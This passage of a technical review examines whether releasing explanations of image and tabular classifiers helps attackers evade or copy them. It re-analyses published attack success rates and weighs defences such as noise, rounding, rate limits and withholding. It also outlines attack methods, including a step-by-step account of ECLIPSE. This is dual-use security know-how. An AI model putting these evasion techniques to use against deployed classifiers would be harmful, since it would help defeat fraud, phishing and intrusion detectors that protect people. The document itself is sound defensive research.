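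An attacker who has signed scores can take their absolute values and run the sampling attack with the same result, according to Quan and colleagues, so signed scores are no safer to release than magnitudes. The attacker can also train a surrogate. After 8,000 soft-label queries, the surrogate attack succeeded on 66.7 per cent of images with SmoothGrad and 53.3 per cent with integrated gradients, compared with 48.6 and 33.3 per cent for the magnitudes. If the attacker picks the best attack for each budget, signed scores give a higher success rate at every budget in both tables. The crossover comes from the transfer attack, so a comparison of release forms should use the best attack for each form.

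Quan and colleagues tested no other forms, so there are no success rates for rescaled, positive-only, clipped, ranked or coarse explanations.

### Query savings

Besides reporting success rates, Quan and colleagues state in their discussion that attacks need about ten times fewer queries when explanations give signed scores, and two to five times fewer when they give magnitudes.

A reader can roughly check these factors against the tables. The search without an explanation reached 20 per cent success in the soft-label test and 18.6 per cent in the hard-label test after 8,000 queries. Linear interpolation between the published query budgets gives an estimate of how many queries each explanation-guided attack needed to reach the same success rate.

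| Explanation | Soft-label, signed | Soft-label, magnitude-only | Hard-label, signed | Hard-label, magnitude-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | More than 8 times | 2.5 times | More than 8 times | 1.6 times |
| SmoothGrad | More than 8 times | 4.6 times | More than 8 times | 1.3 times |
| Integrated gradients | More than 8 times | 1.7 times | More than 8 times | 1.4 times |
| Stated by Quan and colleagues | More than 10 times | 3 to 5 times | About 10 times | 2 times |

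The signed factors are compatible with the paper's claim, but for SmoothGrad and integrated gradients under soft-label access, the saving exists only up to a success rate of about 25 per cent. The transfer attack never exceeded that rate, so the factor has no meaning at 50 per cent.

The factors for magnitude-only explanations fit worse. At 1,000 soft-label queries, the attack's success rate was 6.7 per cent both with and without integrated gradients. Later, the explanation reduced the number of queries needed by less than a factor of two. All three hard-label factors are also below two. The paper's hard-label curves run to 10,000 queries, and its factor may have been calculated at a higher success level than the one used here.

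This matters because Quan and colleagues use the factors to assign risk classes. A five- to tenfold reduction in queries is high risk, a two- to fivefold reduction is medium, and anything smaller is low. By the table above, magnitude-only gradients under hard-label access would be low risk, yet they raised the success rate at 8,000 queries from 18.6 to 55.9 per cent. Success rises so steeply with the number of queries that a small reduction in the queries needed can accompany a large gain in success at a fixed number. An operator who caps each user's requests should therefore look at the success rate at that cap.

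### How much weight the numbers can bear

The paper describes its measurements inconsistently. It says the reported values are averages over successful attacks on 100 correctly classified images. A success rate averaged over successful attacks would always be 100 per cent, so that description fits only a measure such as query count. Elsewhere the paper calls the plotted soft-label quantity a median success rate, which would require repeated runs that it does not describe.

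The number of images is also in doubt. With 100 images, every rate would be a whole percentage, but most of the published rates have decimals. In the soft-label table, 33 of the 39 entries match thirtieths after rounding, such as 23/30 for 76.7 per cent. In the hard-label table, 27 of the 33 entries match fifty-ninths after rounding, and another three are off by 0.1 percentage points. A random percentage with one decimal place would match a thirtieth about 3 per cent of the time and a fifty-ninth about 6 per cent of the time. Quan and colleagues very probably used 30 images in the soft-label test and 59 in the hard-label test.

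One of the exceptions is the SmoothGrad magnitude-only row. No single number of images up to 100 could produce all three of its rates (17.7, 27.1 and 48.6 per cent), and the clearer of the two crossovers depends on that row.

The paper gives no confidence intervals. The next table shows 95 per cent intervals for plain gradients, assuming samples of 30 and 59 images. It uses Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples and for rates near 0 or 100 per cent.

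| Test | Queries | Signed | Magnitude-only | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-label | 1,000 | 23 of 30 (59–88%) | 3 of 30 (3–26%) | 2 of 30 (2–21%) |
| Soft-label | 8,000 | 25 of 30 (66–93%) | 14 of 30 (30–64%) | 6 of 30 (10–37%) |
| Hard-label | 1,000 | 36 of 59 (48–72%) | 1 of 59 (0–9%) | 1 of 59 (0–9%) |
| Hard-label | 8,000 | 59 of 59 (94–100%) | 33 of 59 (43–68%) | 11 of 59 (11–30%) |

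The difference in attack success between signed and magnitude-only gradients is well beyond sampling error. So is the difference between magnitude-only gradients and no explanation after 8,000 hard-label queries, where magnitudes raise the success rate by 37 percentage points, with an uncertainty interval of roughly 20 to 52.

The evidence that magnitudes help in the soft-label setting is weaker. If the 14 and 6 successes came from separate samples, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 5 per cent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. But the attacks presumably ran on the same images, so a paired comparison could give much stronger evidence. If the attack using magnitudes broke all six images that the blind search broke, plus eight more, the probability of a gap that large arising by chance would be below 1 per cent. The paper does not include the per-image results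 needed for this comparison.

The evidence for the crossovers is weaker still. For integrated gradients, the attack using magnitudes succeeded on ten images and the transfer attack on seven. For SmoothGrad, the magnitude attack led by six or seven images, if the sample was 30. The theory of bias predicts a crossover and flat success rates for the transfer attack as queries increase. The rates are flat from 1,000 to 8,000 queries, which is better evidence for the effect than the final percentages.

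Another possibility is that the 59 images are the ones, out of 100, on which the signed-gradient attack eventually succeeded. That would explain the phrase about successful attacks and the 100 per cent success rate at 8,000 queries. The success rates across all 100 images would then be 59, 33 and 11 per cent instead of 100, 56 and 19. The forms would rank the same, but the attacks would succeed less often. This is only a guess, and the soft-label table does not show the same pattern, since no attack there succeeded on all 30 images.

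The intervals account only for sampling error from the choice of images. They do not account for the use of a single classifier, the fixed λ of 0.9 or the unreported noise scale, any of which could change the results by more than the sampling error does. In practice, the use of a single classifier worries me most.

 No later study appears to have repeated the comparison of forms on a second model, defended or undefended.

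Other work on explanation-guided evasion does not isolate the effect of the signs. Vu and colleagues used only signed scores, without comparing them to unsigned ones. *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* compared attacks guided by signed explanations with unguided attacks, so the drop in accuracy it reports measures the value of the whole explanation, not the signs alone.

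### Evidence from copying models

The most careful experiment on what an explanation contributes involves a different attack, copying models trained on tabular data. *Cutpurse* examines the components of the method in *AUTOLYCUS* (2023), which uses LIME or SHAP scores to guide the copying.

LIME gives this attacker a ranking of the features. It also sorts continuous values into bins, so a response might report that the temperature lies between 12 and 21 degrees, and those bin edges suggest values to try next. SHAP returns scores without edges. *Cutpurse* points out that LIME's default edges are just the quartiles of its background data, so they carry no information about the model, although *AUTOLYCUS* calls the edges decision boundaries.

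The experiments covered 30 combinations of six datasets and five model types, and measured fidelity, the share of held-out records on which the copy agrees with the target. Using the ranking instead of randomly chosen features made no clear difference to average fidelity, which changed by −0.16 percentage points with SHAP and −0.64 with LIME (both intervals include zero). Bin edges raised fidelity by 6.66 points on average. In the 12 combinations where edges had clearly helped, the attacker did as well with a grid of edges worked out from other data of the same kind, without querying the service, as with the service's own edges.

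The largest gain came from a logistic regression that recommends crops:

| What the attacker used | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| Random features, no bin edges | 38.9% |
| The service's ranking, no bin edges | 39.5% |
| The service's ranking and bin edges | 80.4% |
| Random features and the attacker's own bin edges | 82.3% |
| The attacker's own bin edges and a better search | 91.6% |

The last two rows show that an attacker who adapts loses no fidelity when the operator withholds the edges. A before-and-after test of the service would have missed this. It would have shown fidelity falling from 80.4 to 39.5 per cent, and the operator would have concluded that the defence worked.

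*Cutpurse* states limits to this result. The service returned probabilities, and the attacker knew the type of model and had some suitable data. When that data covered only 6 of 17 crops or 4 of 10 handwritten digits, the service's edges were better by 5.41 points on average. Rankings also helped in some cases, by 9.8 points for a decision tree that classifies mushrooms.

The results on the crop data do not show that rankings are harmless in evasion attacks on images. That data has seven features and the attack explores three of them for each record, so a random choice often includes an important one. A random choice among 150,528 pixel values is far less likely to include one. Oksuz and colleagues also report that pixel-level image explanations were ineffective in *AUTOLYCUS*, so even the original attack provides little evidence about images.

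The experimental design carries over to evasion attacks. It holds the attack fixed, changes one part of the explanation at a time, and tests whether the attacker could have produced that part independently. The substitute in this case is a map or gradient from a classifier the attacker already owns.

### Have better attacks closed the gap?

Quan and colleagues' hard-label table includes QEBA, an attack that uses the gradients of five other classifiers and needs no explanation from the target. After 8,000 queries, QEBA succeeded on 39.0 per cent of images, compared with 32.2 per cent each for magnitude-only SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. Magnitude-only gradients reached 55.9 per cent, but with 59 images that is not clearly distinguishable from QEBA's result. One of the five classifiers was a ResNet-50, the same architecture as the target, which may have raised QEBA's success rate. Even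 so, an attacker in this test could get most of the benefit of magnitudes from other classifiers.

Attacks have improved since then. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduced ARS-OPT, a label-only attack that searches for the direction in which the decision boundary is nearest. It uses momentum, which means it estimates the slope at a point slightly ahead, in the direction of its recent steps. One version, ARS-OPT-S, also draws its random directions from a 56 by 56 grid instead of the full image, which cuts the number of dimensions by a factor of 16.

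The table gives the average L2 distance from the original photo in targeted attacks on a Swin Transformer, a newer type of image classifier. Quan and colleagues built their hard-label search on HopSkipJumpAttack.

| Queries | HopSkipJumpAttack | ARS-OPT-S |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 51.0 | 34.8 |
| 4,000 | 39.3 | 20.9 |
| 8,000 | 25.6 | 10.7 |
| 20,000 | 12.8 | 3.8 |

ARS-OPT-S brings the average down to 12.5, the limit in Quan and colleagues' test, after about 7,000 queries. HopSkipJumpAttack has not quite got there after 20,000. That is a saving of nearly three times without any explanation, and it exceeds every hard-label saving that magnitudes produced. (An average distance is not a success rate, and the classifiers differ, so the comparison is rough.)

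The newer attack, ARS-OPT-S, has probably overtaken magnitudes as Quan and colleagues used them, but not signed gradients. After 4,000 queries, signed gradients had brought 58 of 59 images within 12.5, while ARS-OPT-S still averaged 20.9 on its own target.

Guidance from the attacker's own classifiers helps most in untargeted attacks. When Ma and colleagues attacked a ResNet-101 using labels only, guidance from a single ResNet-50 reduced the average distance from the original image after 2,000 queries from 21.2 to 7.1. Xu and colleagues attacked CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, and adding two classifiers of their own raised the success rate after 8,000 queries from 28.2 to 76.0 per cent.

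The benefit of guiding the search with a borrowed classifier can disappear in targeted attacks. Against a vision transformer, Ma and colleagues' unguided search reached an average distance of 16.5 after 8,000 queries. With a ResNet-50 as guide, one of their methods reached 15.6, but the other did worse, at 18.1. An explanation from the service describes the attacked model itself, so it may help more where a borrowed classifier fails, though nobody seems to have tested this.

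Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly reported in 2019 that, under soft-label access, SignHunter used 2.5 times fewer queries in total than the best earlier attacks combined. This is about the same saving that magnitude-only gradients gave in the table above. *PriSM* replaces the magnitude map with saliency computed on the attacker's surrogate, which it uses to steer Square Attack, an existing search that changes square patches of the image.

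*Latent Danger Zone* (2025) makes the boldest claim, reporting targeted success on 93.71 per cent of ImageNet images against a DenseNet-169 with an average of 2.12 queries. So few queries allow almost no search, which means the attacker must do nearly all the work beforehand, when training the generator that produces the images. Counting only queries to the target makes the attack look almost effortless. It also makes an explanation look almost useless, because an explanation could save hardly any queries.

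These results weaken the case that magnitudes give attackers much they could not get otherwise. An attacker could still use the service's magnitudes in ARS-OPT-S or Square Attack, and might gain as much as in the older search. To settle the question, researchers could run one strong attack three times on the same images: without a map, with a map from the attacker's own classifier, and with the service's map.

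## Choosing a form to release and testing it

An operator can drop the signs from feature scores, list only the top features, coarsen or round the scores, add noise, limit the number of explanations, give them only to verified users, or withhold them. Most research on these measures concerns attackers who want to copy a model or uncover private data. Oksuz and colleagues compare such defences but exclude ordinary adversarial examples from their review. Their findings suggest how a measure might fail against evasion, but don't show how often it would.

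### Removing detail

Dropping the signs hinders attackers more on images than on small tabular records, and people viewing image explanations need the signs less. In tests by Quan and colleagues, it greatly delayed attacks on photographs. Someone who looks at a heat map of a dog mostly wants to know which part of the picture mattered, and magnitudes show that. In a 20-column credit record, hiding the signs protects very little, because an attacker can measure the slopes. Without the signs, an applicant who sees large scores for income and existing debts also cannot tell which one counted against them.

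The measure fails if another part of the response reveals the signs, such as a second field with a score per class. Oksuz and colleagues describe a similar failure with MemGuard, a defence that disguises a model's confidence scores to stop attackers from working out which records were in the training data. MemGuard leaves explanations unchanged, and attacks that used them still scored 0.872 to 0.885 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A tester should therefore give the attacker the whole response, not just the field the operator has cleaned.

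Listing only the leading features of an image explanation hides most of the gradient's direction. If the gradient entries of a 224 by 224 colour image follow a normal distribution, a vector of only the five largest has a cosine similarity of about 0.025 with the whole gradient. A short list also leaves out small contributions, which can matter to users when one comes from a feature the model should not use, such as a postcode. For tabular inputs, a list of four or five features with their signs is often enough to check whether the data are right.

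An attacker can recover the scores that a short list omits by changing the input. Suppose a linear model has 20 features and the service lists five at a time. The attacker sets the listed features to their baseline values, where they score zero, and sends another request. Four requests reveal all 20 scores. The same method would take about 30,000 requests for the image. Vu and colleagues also point out that when features are correlated, as neighbouring pixels usually are, the importance of one can reveal that of another.

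Rounding does much less. If the service divides normally distributed scores by the largest magnitude and rounds them to one decimal place, the result still has a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the original list. Even the signs alone have a cosine similarity of 0.80. Rounding mainly stops an attacker from working out missing signs from a published sum, which requires exact numbers. It is worth doing in small tables because it barely affects users, but an operator should not rely on it to defend images.

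Averaging over groups of features removes more information. Suppose a service divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and returns one signed average per block, covering all three colours. If the gradient entries within a block are unrelated, the map of 784 averages has a cosine similarity of 0.07 with the gradient. The attacker would have to move the image about 14 times as far along this direction as along the gradient for the same effect, so the map alone is rarely enough for an attack. But a blind search would need nearly 1,600 queries to find an equally good direction. If neighbouring entries are similar, the averages reveal more about the gradient.

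An operator cannot assume that the less detailed of two explanations is safer. Oksuz and colleagues find no general rule that richer explanations leak more. In MEGEX, an attack that copies image classifiers, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped on two datasets but were less effective on a third. More detail increases the risk when it preserves the quantity the attack uses, and an explanation that helps people may discard that quantity.

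### Adding noise

Adding noise to a long list of scores hides the individual scores better than it hides the list's direction. The table shows the cosine between the noisy list and the gradient after a service adds independent random noise to each of the 150,528 entries. The values are derived from the geometry, not from experiments.

| Noise compared with a typical score | Cosine from one response | Cosine from the average of 100 responses |
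|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Equal | 0.71 | 0.995 |
| 10 times | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 100 times | 0.01 | 0.10 |

When the noise is ten times as large as a typical score, the scores look meaningless to the user and rank the features almost at random. Yet the full list of scores still points about 12 times closer to the gradient than a blind search gets with 20 queries, because the errors largely cancel over so many entries. This explains why, as Oksuz and colleagues point out about copying attacks, noise may spoil an attack that uses the scores to choose which features to query but still leave a useful gradient signal.

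An operator can stop an attacker from averaging out the noise over repeated queries by storing the first explanation for each input and returning it every time. The attacker can still change one pixel slightly to get fresh noise on almost the same explanation. Storing one explanation for each group of similar inputs would make this harder, but two users with slightly different inputs might then receive an explanation that fits only one of them.

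The published results vary with the attack, and those for copying and membership attacks don't predict the effect on evasion. Oksuz and colleagues cite a copying attack on image classifiers that lost only 0.49 to 0.65 percentage points of accuracy when the defender perturbed the explanations. They also cite DeepLeak, in which clipping, masking and noise reduced leaks about training membership by 46.5 to 95 per cent, while reducing usefulness by at most 3.3 per cent on average.

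Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025), in *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested noise as a defence against attackers who infer sensitive attributes, such as sex or race, from an explanation. They added four kinds of noise to the output of integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, SHAP and LIME on tabular data, and also tried two defences that change the training. The best result across the three approaches was a 49.47 per cent cut in the attack's risk, with the model's accuracy and the quality of the explanations preserved.

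Local differential privacy adds noise with a formal guarantee. The service randomises each answer before releasing it, so that the probabilities of any two possible true answers producing the released one differ by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger protection. For example, a service could answer "Is this feature important?" truthfully with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73 per cent at ε = 1. An attacker who sees one answer learns little, but the majority of 25 independent answers to the same question is right more than 99 per cent of the time, so the operator has to limit repeated answers as well as choose ε. A smaller ε does not always bring a visible benefit. Allana and colleagues settled on ε = 1 after finding no substantial change in privacy at lower values.

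XRand (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2023) applies local differential privacy to explanations to defend malware classifiers against backdoor attacks. In such an attack, the attacker combines SHAP explanations of many files to find the features the classifier relies on, makes a trigger from those features and blends it into the training data. The attacker can later change a malicious file's classification by adding the trigger to it. XRand randomises the explanations so that the attacker cannot distinguish the important features from the rest, while losing as little explanation quality as possible.

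Vu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on XRand, report that it mitigated these attacks. Oksuz and colleagues consider it a useful precedent but note that its published evaluation does not cover model copying or the privacy attacks in their review. Evasion differs from a backdoor attack because the attacker needs a direction in which to change a single input, rather than a few features that matter across many files. Hiding which features rank highest should weaken a search restricted to those features, but the malware result does not show by how much.

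### Limiting access

A cap on explanation requests works best alongside other measures. It limits how many noisy answers an attacker can average and how far the attacker can work down a list of leading features. It does little when the service returns a raw gradient, since one response can be enough to attack a linear model. An attacker can also reuse an explanation over several steps of the search and otherwise make only ordinary prediction requests, so the operator has to cap both kinds of request. These caps rarely affect honest users, but they do restrict auditors who need thousands of explanations.

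*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) treats rate limits as the main defense against attacks that query the target. Oksuz and colleagues are more cautious, because an attacker can spread requests over many accounts and an attack that needs few requests can look like normal use. A service can also look for runs of similar inputs, though *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) notes that a recent method, OARS, lets attacks evade this detection.

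If only verified users receive explanations, an anonymous attacker gets none, and the operator can trace suspicious requests to a person or company. The public loses access unless the operator also offers a simpler form. A bank could show signed scores to its own staff and send customers the main reasons in words. Security analysts could use SHAP scores to investigate an alert without showing anything to the sender of the suspicious traffic.

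Verification fails when a verified user is dishonest, loses control of an account or passes an explanation on. Oksuz and colleagues recommend distinguishing the person who sends the request, the person whose data the model evaluates, and the attacker, since these may be three different people. They also treat a stored explanation as sensitive data that needs encryption, access controls and a deletion date. A leaked explanation is most useful for evasion if the attacker has the input it explains or a very similar one.

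### Withholding explanations

Withholding explanations stops attackers from getting them directly from the service, but users lose all of their benefits. An attacker who knows that the service uses LIME or a model-agnostic version of SHAP can still run the same method through ordinary prediction requests. If the service uses 1,000 model evaluations to produce one explanation, the attacker has to send about 1,000 requests instead of one. This makes the attack harder, especially under a strict cap on requests, but the attacker can still get the same information from the predictions.

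An attacker can also take the explanation from another model. ECLIPSE, an attack by Panebianco and colleagues, uses a Grad-CAM map of an image classifier that the attacker owns:

1. The attacker computes the map on the local classifier and uses it as a mask, which tightens around the most important regions as the attack proceeds.
2. The attacker nudges a sample of pixel values inside the mask, with one query for each, and records how the target's confidence in the desired class changes.
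3. The attacker blurs these measurements so that neighbouring pixels share them, then changes the image accordingly.
4. The attacker keeps the change if the target's confidence rises, and repeats the process.

Panebianco and colleagues used a DenseNet201 as the local classifier and a ResNet152V2 as the target, and tried to make pictures of cats pass as dogs. They allowed each pixel value to change by at most a tenth of its range. After JPEG compression, the target's confidence in the wrong class fell by less than 0.3 for 89 per cent of ECLIPSE's images, compared with 27 per cent for Square Attack. However, Square Attack needed fewer queries. These results are for the whole attack, including the blurring, so they do not isolate the benefit of the mask.

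ECLIPSE shows that withholding a Grad-CAM map does not stop an attacker from using one. The attack still needs the target's confidence scores and a local classifier trained on a similar task, which an attacker may not have for a specialised model, such as one that reads an unusual type of medical scan. Withholding protects signed pixel scores much better than it protects coarse maps. Given a photo of a cat, any two competent classifiers should rely on roughly the same region, but they can differ in whether brightening a particular pixel raises or lowers the cat score.

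Operators can also keep their defences secret, though this made little difference to transfer attacks in tests by Fenaux and colleagues. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares an adversarial image on a surrogate model and sends it to the target, without using the target to search for the image. The researchers ran nine attacks across 181 models, comparing attackers who knew whether the operator had trained the target to resist adversarial examples with attackers who had to guess. Knowing helped the attacker in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by at most 1.04 percentage points. When the attacker could also choose the best attack, the gain from knowing was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

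So this kind of secrecy gives little protection on average. The study does not directly cover explanations, which can give an attacker thousands of numbers about one input instead of a single fact about the model. I would not use it to argue for or against releasing an attribution.

Hardening the model can protect it without taking anything away from users. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, retrained a phishing detector built with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on examples from Square Attack. Its accuracy under that attack, averaged over a range of perturbation limits, rose from 37.2 to 75.5 per cent, while its accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by 0.1 points. The same retraining made a random forest, another type of tree model, slightly worse on the same data. An operator who hardens a model should repeat the tests of its explanations, because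 retraining changes both the model and the scores.

### The case for detail

How much detail users need in an explanation depends on what they want to do with it. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) lists several uses for someone a model has turned down: checking the data, appealing, considering legal action, improving their situation and asking the decision-maker for more information. A feature's name and value may be enough to catch an incorrect income figure. An applicant who wants to improve their situation also needs to know which way to change the value. A developer who suspects that an image classifier relies on a watermark needs a map detailed enough to show the watermark, but can get that map inside the company.

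Zhong and colleagues say that both the EU and the United States legally require explanations for high-stakes decisions. They cite the EU's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and a 2022 statement by Rohit Chopra, then director of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Chopra said US law gives every rejected credit applicant "the right to a specific explanation", even if the company uses an algorithm it does not understand.

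Zhong and colleagues conclude that such an explanation must be completely faithful to the model's reasoning. That goes beyond Chopra's statement, in which he calls for specific reasons but does not mention feature scores, signs or heat maps. The right he describes also belongs to the applicant, not to everyone who can query the model. The right therefore seems compatible with giving applicants reasons in words while withholding numerical scores from anonymous callers. A bare list of magnitudes would be harder to defend as a specific reason. These references date from 2016 and 2022, so an operator should have a lawyer check the current rules before choosing a form.

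Their own proposal, Faithful Defense, tries to give true reasons that reveal little. It works for models made of if-then rules. Suppose a model rejects everyone with an income below $5,000. The service could tell a 19-year-old applicant that it rejects people aged 20 or younger with an income below $5,000. This is true, but a competitor can't learn from it that the model also rejects older people with low incomes. The method adds up to three conditions, chosen so that the explanation covers as few people as possible.

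In tests on three credit datasets, attackers with 2,000 queries generally found it harder to copy the model from these explanations than from the full rules, although the difference was less clear on one dataset. Sometimes attackers did about as well without the explanations. By comparison, LIME's explanations did not match the model's reasoning. When Zhong and colleagues applied LIME's conditions to other applicants, the conditions wrongly predicted rejection for 3 to 20 per cent of those the model had not rejected.

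The extra conditions can mislead applicants, which the measure of faithfulness does not capture. The 19-year-old may conclude that age played a part and wait two years before applying again, although the model would still reject them. The method is also unlikely to prevent much evasion. Every explanation still includes the condition that caused the rejection, and an attacker can try changing the few listed conditions one at a time. A second rule may still reject the altered application, but the service would then have to explain that rejection too. The tests concern copying, so they do not show how well the method works against evasion.

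### A test protocol

To measure what an explanation adds, a tester has to keep everything else the same. Oksuz and colleagues express this as a difference:

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

Here M is the result of attack A (such as its success rate), o is the prediction, e is the explanation, K is what the attacker already knows, and Q is the query budget. According to the review, many studies change the attack as well as the explanation, so the improvement may come from the new attack. In one membership inference study it covers, a version of the new attack that didn't use explanations also did much better than older attacks.

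For an evasion test, the following steps apply this idea:

1. Fix the model, the inputs, the perturbation limits and the query budgets before running any attack, and use the same ones for every form.
2. Collect the explanations from the live service, exactly as an outside user receives them, with all the other response fields.
3. Run a strong attack with no explanation, and again with a map from a classifier that the attacker owns.
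4. Tell the attacker which form the service uses and let the attacker adapt, for example by undoing a rescaling or averaging noisy answers. Tune these adaptations on separate inputs.
5. Try several attacks on each form, and report the best result at each budget as well as the result of each attack.
6. Count prediction requests, explanation requests and internal model evaluations separately.
7. Report confidence intervals and results for individual inputs.
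8. Measure how well users perform a real task with each form.

Step 4 also applies to the surrogate, the attacker's own classifier. Fenaux and colleagues found that earlier evaluations of transfer attacks used only undefended surrogates, even against defended targets. On CIFAR-10, the best such attack reduced the accuracy of defended models by 4.61 percentage points on average. With a defended surrogate, the best attack reduced it by 17.19 points, so a tester who used only undefended surrogates would have underestimated the damage by a factor of nearly four.

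The right attack also depends on the type of model. Most of the explanation-guided attacks by Quan and colleagues estimate gradients from small changes to the input, which often leave a tree model's output unchanged. Rajhans and Khawarev show how misleading it can be to test tree models with such attacks. They attacked XGBoost models with three methods: ZOO, which estimates gradients; Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help; and HopSkipJumpAttack, which uses only labels.

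| Dataset | Accuracy without an attack | Average under ZOO | Average under HopSkipJumpAttack | Average under Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 98.1% | 98.0% | 65.3% | 36.2% |
| UNSW-NB15 (network traffic) | 97.4% | 88.6% | 80.6% | 29.9% |
| NF-ToN-IoT (connected devices) | 99.8% | 97.3% | 51.6% | 46.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | 99.9% | 99.7% | 89.4% | 43.8% |

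The averages cover perturbation limits from zero to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. A tester who used only ZOO would have judged the phishing detector almost perfectly robust. The gap between ZOO and Square Attack averaged 53 to 58 percentage points in repeats with five random seeds. The attacks had different query budgets, but ZOO had the larger one on the phishing data: 980 queries at each limit, compared with 150 for Square Attack. Increasing ZOO's steps tenfold on that dataset made no difference.

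If a tester compared explanation forms on a tree model using only gradient-estimating attacks, every form might appear equally safe. But an attacker could still use the SHAP scores the service returns in other ways, such as choosing which features to push across a threshold. Tests on tree models therefore need at least one search that does not estimate gradients, guided by each form in turn. The changes a test makes to the inputs also have to be possible in practice. Rajhans and Khawarev changed each feature independently, which they acknowledge can produce network records that no real connection could generate.

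Counting requests in two ways helps the tester identify what kind of advantage an explanation gives. Suppose each explanation takes 1,000 internal evaluations and the attacker requests 100 explanations. The tester should compare this attack with one that gets 100 extra prediction requests, since a rate limit might count each explanation as one request, and with one that gets 100,000, to match the internal evaluations. If the attack beats only the first, the explanations are a convenience, because the attacker could have done as well with more prediction requests. If it beats both, the explanations provide something that predictions do not supply efficiently.

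The number of inputs determines how small a difference the test can detect. If an attack succeeds on 40 of 200 images, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 15 to 26 per cent. Testing two forms on the same images makes the comparison more precise. Suppose an attack on 500 images succeeds on 60 only with an explanation and on 20 only without one. The explanation adds 8 percentage points to the success rate, with an interval of about 4.6 to 11.4. A result of no successes also needs an interval, since an attack that fails on all 300 images tested could still have a true success rate of about 1 per cent.

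Usefulness is harder to measure, because standard metrics for explanations can rise with the same property that helps an attacker. Allana and colleagues use faithfulness correlation, which removes groups of features and checks how well the sum of their scores predicts the change in the output. For the four-feature linear model, if each feature has an even chance of being in a group, this correlation equals the cosine between the displayed scores and the gradient. An operator who used it to weigh usefulness against risk would be measuring both with the same number.

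Stability scores need care too. Rajhans and Khawarev's index compares how much an explanation changes at small perturbations with how much it changes at the largest one. In one test it rated XGBoost's explanations as more stable than a random forest's, although its scores had moved about ten times as far. (The two models also express their SHAP values in different units.)

A better test asks people to do a task with each form of explanation. Applicants could look for an incorrect entry in their record, or choose the change most likely to reverse a decision. Developers could look for a shortcut that the tester has planted in the model. The tester records how often they succeed and how long they take, and compares the results with those of a group that receives no explanation. If users find the planted shortcut as often with block averages as with signed pixel scores, and the best attack succeeds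 less often with the averages, the operator has no good reason to release the pixel scores.
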